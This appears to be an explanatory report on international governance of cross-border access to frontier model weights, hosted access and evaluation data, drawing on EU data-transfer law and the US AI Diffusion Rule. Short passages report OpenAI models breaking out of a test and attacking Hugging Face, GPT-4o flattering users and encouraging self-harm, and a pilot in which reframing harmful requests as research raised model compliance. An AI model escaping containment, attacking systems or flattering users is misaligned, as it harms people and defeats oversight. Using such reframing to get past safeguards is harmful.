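# International governance of cross-border access to frontier model weights and evaluation data

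## What crosses the border: weights, access and evaluation data

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. The governance of cross-border access is the set of laws, orders, contracts and informal understandings that determine who outside a model's home country may hold a copy of it, who may use it and how soon, and who may see its safety test results. Much of this governance is improvised. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a US export-control order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models for users everywhere. Companies abroad learned that a tool they used could become unavailable within hours.

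### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights, through a very long series of multiplications and additions, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training starts with useless weights and makes small adjustments to them, over trillions of fragments of text, until the predictions are good. Anyone with the trained weights, some fairly ordinary code and enough computing hardware can run or alter the model without the developer.

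Copying a model's weights costs little compared with producing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, according to Adam Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a gigabit connection in under five hours.

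Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that "open-source" is usually the wrong word for an open-weight release, because the developer often withholds the training data and much of the code.

A downloaded copy of a model's weights does not expire or need further contact with the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a similar fault appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads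 a month, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not change the copies already downloaded.

Withdrawing published weights quickly does not help much. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2 and took them down a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Takedowns are still a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Licence terms are less effective. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

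A copy of a model's weights becomes outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and if that gap holds, models that anyone can download will before long match weights that leak today. This limits the commercial loss but not the danger, since a model that can help with an attack this year can still help with it next year, and being able to recall the weights would probably matter most in the months before defenders catch up.

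### Four ways across

Suppose a company has trained a closed-weight model, here called Heron, and people in another country want some part of it.

The company could publish Heron's weights for download, which would give everyone who downloads them a complete working model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and cap use, spot odd activity, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The company would lose all of these powers over each downloaded copy. Users could easily disable any filter outside the weights, and Casper and colleagues add that enough further training will undo the safeguards inside any model.

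After a developer releases weights, others can still exercise some control over their use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to the platforms that distribute weights and the companies that run them for customers, both of which can check identities and watch for misuse. Researchers can also watermark weights or work out which model a variant descends from, which lets them identify a copy but not retrieve it. The benefits of open release are considerable: private use on local machines, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, independent auditing, and less dependence on a few suppliers.

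A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, but it can stage the release by giving the model to successive groups of users and deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. According to CTC Sentinel, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, it could still have decided not to publish them.

Overseas deployment means placing a copy of the weights on servers in another country, whoever runs them. If Heron's developer operates the servers itself, it can log, update and delete much as it does at home. If a local firm operates them, the developer's control depends on the contract and the hardware. Google already sells closed-weight models on such terms. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes Gemini models that run on the customer's own certified hardware, inside "confidential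 virtual machines", which are sealed environments meant to stop the hardware's owner from reading their contents. In April 2026, Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, also described a version with no outside connection, which presumably means Google can't monitor the customer's use in real time.

Model weights can leak when they are hosted in a foreign data centre. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in rented data centres, argues that sealed environments are not enough, because an attacker who reaches the chips' memory can still rebuild the model from the weights stored there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds risks that encryption does not address. The host government may have legal powers to compel disclosure or change operations, and it may use the facility as leverage in a dispute. The facility may also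 be attacked, as in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. In the Brookings paper's view, whether foreign hosting is acceptable depends on which workloads go to which country, and on what conditions.

Weights kept within a country can still be stolen. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), that means they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. This is only partly reassuring, because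 a competent spy service would keep a theft secret.

Far more often, a foreign user sends prompts to Heron on its home servers through a website or a programming interface (API). This is called hosted access, and the weights stay with the provider. The user gets answers, while the provider keeps a record of the conversation and can refuse requests, slow the service, ban the user or replace the model at will. Here the user carries more of the risk, since their questions sit on a foreign server and the service may stop.

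A model's abilities can leak through hosted access by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite its regional restrictions. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about this, at least in Moonshot's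 case. Distillation produces a model that resembles the original in the areas queried, not a copy of the original.

The remaining crossing involves only evaluation data. A government institute abroad wants to know whether Heron is dangerous, and the developer sends it test tasks and transcripts of earlier runs. The developer keeps the weights and can still change Heron, though each change makes the old results a poorer guide. It can log the transfer, but not who later reads or copies the files. The same is true of published weights, but writing new tasks costs much less than training a new model. In practice, a tester will often want hosted access as well, perhaps with some safeguards off, which adds the risks of that access to those of sharing the data.

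### Evaluation data

Evaluations systematically assess what a model can do, how it fails and what effects it may have. Evaluation data is everything that goes into or comes out of an evaluation. There are five kinds, each sensitive for different reasons.

Test tasks become unreliable when they leak. If the questions end up in the training text of Heron's successor, its score will rise even though its ability has not. This is called data contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the internet in bulk. A developer can also deliberately train a model to pass the test. Leaked tasks on weapons or hacking carry a further risk, because a good set of questions shows which steps of an attack are hardest. CTC Sentinel reports that a US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to keep their process for testing cyber abilities classified.

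Elicitation methods are techniques testers use to draw out abilities that a plain question would miss, through careful wording, added tools, more computing time or further training. They can affect a result as much as the task does. Hadley describes a pilot test of 27 models in which testers kept the technical content of a harmful request the same and changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. A tester without good methods will therefore underestimate what a model can do, and someone who obtains those methods for misuse will get more out of the model.

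Transcripts record what the model wrote and did during a run, sometimes with its reasoning. They contain the tasks and often reveal the methods. If the model complied with a dangerous request, the transcript contains the dangerous answer. Transcripts are also good material for distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists reasoning traces among the rich outputs that let competitors replicate a model's abilities without bearing the cost of development.

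Scores are mostly harmless by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack of 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American systems. An attacker can use such scores to choose a model, and a rival can use them to judge how far behind it is. Where a rule sets a threshold, a score can also determine whether a model goes on sale. But a foreign government can't check a score without the tasks, methods and transcripts, which are riskier to send.

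Evaluation data can also include details of weaknesses, such as a way past Heron's safeguards or a flaw that Heron discovered in other people's software. Until someone repairs the weakness, readers can use the description to exploit it. In December 2026, ProtoThema reports, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. The discoveries themselves remained undisclosed. The people who run the vulnerable systems need such details most, and many of them live in other countries. Timing disclosure is even harder for open-weight models, because a repair does not reach the copies already in circulation.

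### Four legal tools

The instruments that governments might apply to these crossings are all older than frontier AI.

An export licence is the government permission an exporter needs to transfer a controlled item to a foreign place or person. The US Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it has done with Nvidia for certain products bound for China. In US export law, a "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, wherever they are, or any foreign company or government. An engineer working in California on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person.

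An adequacy decision is a finding by one jurisdiction that another protects something well enough for it to be sent there without case-by-case permission. The European Commission has made such a finding about Japan, so a Paris retailer may send customer records to Tokyo without seeking permission for each transfer. The Commission assesses a whole country's rules, whereas a licensing authority usually assesses one item and one recipient.

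Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's tests or certificates instead of repeating the tests. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country certifies that a radio meets the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the certificate and lets the radio in. For AI, Heron's test results would cross the border, and the receiving country would accept them instead of running a second test.

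A transfer window is a fixed period in which transfers may continue, or must be brought into compliance, while the rules change. After Britain left the EU's data-protection system at the end of 2020, personal data could still flow there from the EU for up to six months while the European Commission decided whether British data protection was adequate.

Developers and governments also grant access informally, by approving organisations as "trusted partners" that can use a model before or without general release. Anthropic judged one of its Mythos models too dangerous for the public and let a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it.

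### What the parties want

Almost everyone wants to prevent misuse and theft. A thief who had Heron's weights could strip out the safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains its developer. Keeping an advantage is a different aim, though the same measures often serve both. NSA, CISA and FBI object to distillation partly because it threatens "U.S. technological leadership", which is a reason to keep abilities from law-abiding competitors as well as criminals. The two aims conflict when an ally's banks ask for early access to find their own weaknesses, because refusing them may protect a lead but leaves the banks easier to attack.

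Other countries want to defend themselves and to check the models they depend on. ORF Middle East observes that no financial institution outside the United States can compel a private American company to grant the access to Mythos that the institution's regulators think it needs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. Open models can help defenders directly. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model.

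Trade also matters, since developers want foreign customers and customers want cheap, capable models. That same month, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face signed an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because of their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance. It called their distribution a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China. Foreign customers of American companies have a similar but more immediate worry about hosted access, because a supplier of hosted access can turn off the current model, not just withhold the next version as a supplier of open weights can.

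## European data-protection law: adequacy decisions and transfer windows for personal data

Since 1995, European law has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries that protect it poorly. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a hospital record or an entry in a shop's mailing list. Without the ban, companies could get round European privacy rules by sending data abroad, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). noyb is a campaign group founded by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer whose complaints about Facebook led to the two most important judgments on the subject. The ban has always had exceptions, and some proposals for AI would borrow mainly these exceptions.

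### Legal ways out of the EU

The current rules are in Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Luxembourg's data-protection regulator, the CNPD, provides the full text on its page *Chapter V*. According to *Transfers of Personal Data* (2019), a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an exporter should first check whether the destination has an adequacy decision.

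Article 45 of the GDPR governs adequacy decisions. The European Commission must consider the other country's privacy law, the rule of law there, the powers of police and intelligence services to obtain data, the rules for passing data on to further countries, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. It must also consider whether the country has an independent regulator with real powers, and what international commitments the country has made. A decision can cover a whole country, or a territory or sector within it.

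The Commission must review each adequacy decision at least every four years and monitor developments between reviews. If protection falls below the standard, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and open talks with the country concerned. Such a repeal is not retroactive, so earlier transfers remain lawful. In an emergency the Commission can act immediately.

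Most countries have no adequacy decision, so Article 46 requires the exporter to provide the protection itself. Exporters usually do this by signing standard contractual clauses, drafted by the Commission, with the recipient. If a Paris retailer hires a payroll firm in India, for example, the clauses oblige the firm to protect the data of the retailer's employees, and they give those employees rights against the firm. A corporate group can instead adopt binding corporate rules for all its companies, but a regulator has to approve them.

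Article 49 contains the exceptions for exporters with neither an adequacy decision nor safeguards, but they were not meant to cover routine transfers such as those needed to run a social network. For example, a travel agent may send a guest's name to a foreign hotel because the booking requires it. Other grounds include explicit consent after a warning about the risks, a legal claim, an important public interest, and a threat to someone's life. As a last resort, an exporter may make a transfer that is not repetitive, involves few people and serves its own compelling interest, but it must inform the regulator.

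### "Essentially equivalent"

In 2000 the Commission found that American companies offered adequate protection if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles, a voluntary privacy code. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had done so. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency led Schrems to complain to the Irish regulator, which oversees Facebook's European subsidiary. The regulator declined to investigate, partly because of the Commission's 2000 decision. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

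In *Schrems* (2015), usually known as Schrems I, the CJEU ruled on 6 October 2015 that a national regulator must examine a complaint about data transfers to another country even when an adequacy decision exists. Only the CJEU, however, can declare the decision invalid. The Court also held that a country's protection is "adequate" if it is in practice "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, even if its rules and methods differ. The Commission must keep checking whether this is so, because a country's law can change, and judges should review its findings strictly because so many people's rights are at stake.

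Safe Harbour failed this test because, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact "ensures" adequate protection through its law or international commitments. The Court therefore did not need to examine the content of the Safe Harbour principles, which in any case bound companies and not the American authorities. It added that general state access to the content of communications, and the lack of any legal remedy, compromised the essence of fundamental rights.

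The Commission tried again in July 2016 with a decision based on the Privacy Shield, a stricter code with added assurances from the US government. Schrems had meanwhile reformulated his complaint to address Facebook's use of standard clauses. On 16 July 2020, in *Case C-311/18* (Schrems II), the CJEU annulled the Privacy Shield decision too, this time after closely examining US surveillance law.

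It found two main faults, the first in the scope of surveillance. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US court approved whole programmes once a year and did not check whether agencies had properly targeted individuals. The statute set no limits that protected foreigners. Executive Order 12333 allowed agencies to collect data in bulk as it travelled to the United States, without judicial review. A presidential directive restrained both kinds of surveillance, but the US government conceded that nobody could enforce it in court.

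The second fault was the lack of a remedy, since Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints. Privacy Shield had created an ombudsperson to handle them, but this was a State Department official who reported to the Secretary of State and had no particular protection against dismissal. The Court also found no sign that the ombudsperson could give the intelligence services binding orders.

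The CJEU left the standard clauses in force but made them much harder to use. Because a contract between two companies can't bind a government, the exporter and the recipient must check before sending any data whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to comply with the clauses. If it doesn't, the exporter must add protections, and if those are not enough, it must stop the transfer. The recipient must warn the exporter when it can no longer comply, and must then return or destroy the data it holds, including copies. If the exporter continues anyway, the national regulator must intervene.

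The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, finalised its advice on extra protections in June 2021. It accepted encrypted backups in America if the exporter alone held the keys. But where an American cloud provider needed to read the data to provide its service, and the authorities there had excessive powers to demand it, the Board could not think of an effective technical measure. Much ordinary business relied on such transfers. The Paris retailer's lawyers now had to assess a foreign country's surveillance law, which the Commission had twice failed to do properly.

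### The Data Privacy Framework

The third EU-US arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023. American companies certify to the US Department of Commerce that they will follow the framework's privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, can act against those that don't. The adequacy decision covers only participating companies, which numbered more than 3,700 in November 2026.

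President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to answer the objections of the Court of Justice of the European Union about US surveillance. The order limits intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate. It also led to the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the US Justice Department rather than the judiciary and can make binding decisions on complaints from Europeans.

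Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025), he also sits on the board of the French data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the higher Court of Justice on 31 October.

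The appeal notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), lists four grounds. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave them too exposed to the government, and that the court is not a tribunal "established by law" because it has no basis in legislation. The General Court had considered whether the court's founding text contained enough safeguards, regardless of that text's formal status. The other two grounds concern bulk collection. Latombe wants an independent body to authorise collection beforehand, whereas the General Court accepted judicial review afterwards. He also objects that the president may secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies can collect data in bulk.

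The facts behind the Commission's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States have changed. In January 2025, President Trump removed three Democrats from the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, notes that this left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review of the complaints system. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Commission's decision had described the FTC as independent and cited the protection against dismissal that the Court struck down.

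noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter to the Commission written the next day, called for an orderly repeal. The letter argued that EU treaty law requires an independent regulator while the US constitution now forbids one, so a change of president would not solve the problem. European regulators were more guarded. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the Commission on 31 July to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework.

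US and EU officials say the litigation makes little difference. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that at a conference in November 2026, the US official in charge of the framework argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises as before. A Commission official said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data.

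That reply is only partly convincing. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) correctly notes that American privacy law has not changed, although the FTC's enforcement may now follow presidential priorities more closely. But Article 45 tells the Commission to consider a regulator's independence as well as its powers, and the judges in Schrems II faulted the Privacy Shield partly because its ombudsperson could be dismissed. The review court's position is less clear. IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (2026) disputes that the ruling also undoes that court. The ruling concerned limits that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the review court's independence rests on an executive order. The court may therefore be unaffected by the ruling, but a president can also revoke the order.

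Latombe's appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting a separate challenge. The appeal may be poorly suited to the new objections. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the General Court judged the facts as they stood in 2023, and Latombe filed the four grounds eight months before the Supreme Court ruled. In Schrems I, however, the Court of Justice said that judges must also consider what has happened since the Commission's decision. A new case referred by a national court, as both of Schrems's were, would raise the objections more directly.

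### Time to adjust

When the legal basis for a transfer disappears, a company can rarely move its data or rewrite its contracts immediately. EU institutions have sometimes given companies time to do this and sometimes refused, and the legal protection companies had during that time has varied widely.

After Schrems I, the national regulators offered an informal grace period. On 16 October 2015, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, they gave the EU and the United States until the end of January 2016 to find a solution, after which they said they might take coordinated enforcement action. *G29 issues its first statement on Schrems* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2015) reports that the regulators' statement also declared that transfers still relying on Safe Harbour were already unlawful. The regulators had no power to postpone a judgment. Coordinated action was unlikely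 during the grace period, but individuals could still complain and a national regulator could still act.

The deadline passed without a finished agreement. Negotiators announced the Privacy Shield on 2 February 2016, and the Commission adopted its decision on 12 July. Regulators did not carry out the joint campaign they had threatened, but in June the Hamburg regulator imposed small fines on three companies that had been slow to replace Safe Harbour.

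In Schrems II, the CJEU considered keeping the Privacy Shield decision in effect for a time to avoid a "legal vacuum", but declined because companies could still use the exceptions in Article 49. A week later, on 23 July 2020, the European Data Protection Board confirmed in published answers to common questions that there was no grace period. The Court's reasoning is correct in principle, but the exceptions are for particular situations, and a company that sends its whole customer database to an American cloud provider every night would struggle to rely on them. Most companies turned to standard clauses, which came with a new duty to assess American law.

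Britain's departure from the EU's data-protection system was easier to plan for because the date was known in advance. The EU and Britain included a bridging period in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement. From 1 January 2021, EU law would not treat data sent to Britain as a transfer to an outside country, so the data could still be sent lawfully. The period would last four months, plus two more unless either side objected, and would end early if the Commission adopted adequacy decisions. In return, Britain had to keep the data-protection law it had on 31 December 2020, and could not use certain powers, such as approving its own transfer clauses, without the EU's agreement. The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on Britain, one for general data and one for law enforcement, on 28 June 2021, two days before the extended period would have ended.

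The EU's two adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom were the first to carry an expiry date, 27 June 2025, because the Commission expected British law to diverge from the EU's. As that date approached, the UK Parliament was still finishing a reform of data protection, and the Commission did not want to assess a law that was still changing. On 24 June 2025 it extended the decisions by six months, to 27 December. It then examined the new law and, on 19 December, renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031, so data transfers continued without interruption. The Commission must act to keep a decision with an expiry date in force, whereas an ordinary decision continues until someone ends it.

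The Commission also allowed a transition period when it replaced the standard contractual clauses. It adopted the new set on 4 June 2021, and exporters could use the old ones in new contracts until 27 September. Contracts signed by then remained a valid legal basis for transfers until 27 December 2022, provided that the processing stayed the same and the clauses still gave appropriate protection. Because of the second condition, exporters still had to carry out the checks required by Schrems II during the transition.

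Regulators can also set a deadline for a single company. In a decision dated 12 May 2023, the Irish regulator found that Meta had continued to send Europeans' data to the United States after Schrems II under clauses that did not solve the problems the Court had identified. The regulator had planned only to order a halt to future transfers, but other national regulators wanted more. A binding decision of the European Data Protection Board required it to add an order covering data already in the United States and a fine, which the Irish regulator set at €1.2 billion.

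Meta had five months from notification to suspend further transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing the data it had already transferred, including by storing it in the United States. The deadlines fell in October and November 2023, so Facebook could keep running in Europe until then, although the transfers were still unlawful. In July, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, which Meta joined, and the company never had to stop the transfers. Had the second deadline taken effect, the regulator would have found it hard to know whether every copy was gone, a problem that also arises with model weights.

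The Commission and the parties to a treaty can make transfers lawful for a fixed time, whereas a regulator that waits to enforce a judgment leaves exporters legally exposed. This is why noyb, which wants the current framework to end, asked the Commission in a letter to repeal it with "reasonable transition periods". If the Court annuls the framework instead, companies may again face what the letter calls a "compliance cliff".

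### Complaints about the system

The most common complaint is that the system is slow. Schrems complained about Facebook on 25 June 2013, and it took nearly ten years and two judgments of the EU's highest court to produce the order against Meta. The Commission can be slow even when it knows something is wrong. In November 2013 it concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue in its existing form, but it chose to negotiate because it worried that revocation would hurt the companies involved. Safe Harbour stayed in force for almost two more years, until the Court struck it down.

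Defenders of the adequacy process can reply that assessing a foreign legal system takes time, and that the work spares thousands of companies from doing it themselves. Companies can use standard clauses in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of slow approval, but not of leaving a faulty approval in place.

Critics also say that politics drives adequacy decisions. The Commission judges countries with which the EU wants to trade, and the sums are large. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) quotes an American official who defends the framework on the same economic grounds. American critics object that the Court tests American surveillance against standards that Europe's own intelligence services partly escape, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. In Schrems II the Court answered only that this treaty rule concerns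 member states and does not help a foreign government.

The Court has twice overruled the Commission on its most valuable data agreement, which is the best reply to the charge that adequacy decisions are political. The first annulment led the United States to create an ombudsperson, and the second led it to create a review court with binding powers. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, still considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Satish asks whether the cycle of annulment and replacement shows that the whole approach to EU-US transfers is flawed. It at least shows that an adequacy decision cannot settle a dispute about surveillance powers the other country does not intend to give up.

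Adequacy decisions may also describe the law better than they describe what happens to people's data. The Commission's own 2013 review of Safe Harbour found that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply, and that every company in the US surveillance programme PRISM appeared to be certified. The Court responded by requiring protection that works in practice, but courts mostly examine legal texts, and Latombe's appeal is largely about how far a text can guarantee independence.

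American officials point out that complaints go through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before they reach the FTC. That may resolve many disputes, but it also means the FTC's own enforcement is seldom tested. Individuals now have some prospect of compensation. In January 2025, in Bindl v Commission, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a German man €400 in damages after one of its websites sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without a proper legal basis. Satish thinks the ruling could lead to large class actions if the current framework is invalidated.

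## The US AI Diffusion Rule: a licence for weights and a list of approved countries

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a list of countries whose companies could receive the weights of American frontier models without individual permission. The list was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences. Most of the rule dealt with the chips that train and run models, but it also created a new export control for weights. The rule set out in detail who could hold a copy of a model, where, and how securely, and its list of countries worked somewhat like a set of EU adequacy decisions. The department never enforced the control on weights and removed it on 19 November 2026.

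### Which weights needed a licence

US export law sorts controlled items into numbered classifications. The rule added classification 4E091, which covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The count includes training after the initial run, such as fine-tuning.

A technical note to the classification explains how to count training operations. In a simple model, for each piece of training data, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the error. Training therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. Suppose Heron, the invented closed-weight model from earlier, has a trillion weights and was trained on 17 trillion pieces of text. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 ×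 10^26, just over the threshold.

Distilling Heron into a smaller model would not have avoided the control. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it.

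The Bureau chose the number of training operations as a proxy because it broadly tracks a model's performance, and promised to consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because copies of smaller models were already in use around the world. China's later draft export rules set a threshold close to this.

The classification excluded open-weight models. At the time, the Bureau knew of none that had passed 10^26 operations. Someone who adapted an open-weight model could also export the result freely if the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. (The rule's explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

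Under this exclusion, Heron's developer could have published the weights for anyone to download, including in China, without a licence, but would have needed one to give a single copy to a Swiss bank. The Bureau argued that open models help small companies and safety researchers, and that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks. It also observed that developers guarded their best closed models closely, so it presumably did not expect them to publish those models to avoid needing a licence.

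The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since anyone could download a better model instead of stealing one. The threshold would therefore have risen with each advance in open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Open-weight models have lately been less than a year behind the best closed ones, so few closed models would have stayed subject to the rule for long.

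The test for this second exclusion was flawed because it compared training operations rather than abilities. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the leading open-weight model. But the Bureau noted that closed developers had unpublished methods that got more ability out of the same computing power. With such methods, a developer could have built an exempt model stronger than any open one.

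### Who could hold a copy

The rule required a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country, unless an exception applied. The exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Under the exception, these companies could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. Companies headquartered elsewhere had to apply for a licence, and the Bureau would presume that it should refuse.

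The rule did not restrict hosted access, so people abroad could have kept using Heron that way. It also exempted the permanent staff of companies from listed countries, so a foreign engineer working for Heron's developer in California could have handled the weights without a licence.

A company that used the exception had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security conditions. Under the first set, the building and its computer systems had to meet the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

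The second set was specific to AI. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, and the operator had to cap the rate at which data could leave through each connection. If a connection's cap was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow API. Heron's weights would fill two terabytes, so the restriction would apply to any connection with a cap of about 127 kilobytes a second or more, which is slower than ordinary home broadband.

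The third set covered staff. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data centre and turn down anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.

Three invented transfers of Heron's weights show how these provisions fit together.

Suppose first that a Dutch software company wants to run Heron on its own servers in Amsterdam. The Netherlands is on the list, so the company needs no licence if its data centre meets the security conditions. It could also keep a copy in a data centre it owns in Brazil, which is not on the list.

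Next, the London branch of a Swiss bank asks for a copy. Britain is on the list, but the exception does not apply because the bank is headquartered in Switzerland, which is not. One passage in the preamble mentions only the destination, which suggests that the Bureau would lean towards approval. Under the regulation itself, however, the decision depends on the location of the headquarters, and the Bureau must presume refusal. Better security at the London site would not qualify the bank for the exception.

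Finally, an engineering company based in São Paulo wants Heron's weights. It needs a licence and should expect a refusal. But it could still use Heron through an API, perhaps served from the Dutch company's data centre in the same city.

The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer abroad trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US export controls, the model's weights came under those controls too. A Paris company that trained its own model on such chips in France would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even if it had finished the training on other hardware. The Bureau thought it impossible to reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The rule would therefore have covered much of the world's frontier development.

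### How far the list resembled adequacy

Like an EU adequacy decision, the list replaced case-by-case permission with a general judgement about a country. The Bureau required the government to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. Elsewhere, the preamble describes the second criterion as economic benefit. The first criterion resembles the European Commission's assessment of a country's data-protection law, but the second mostly concerns political alignment, which is not a criterion under Article 45 of the GDPR.

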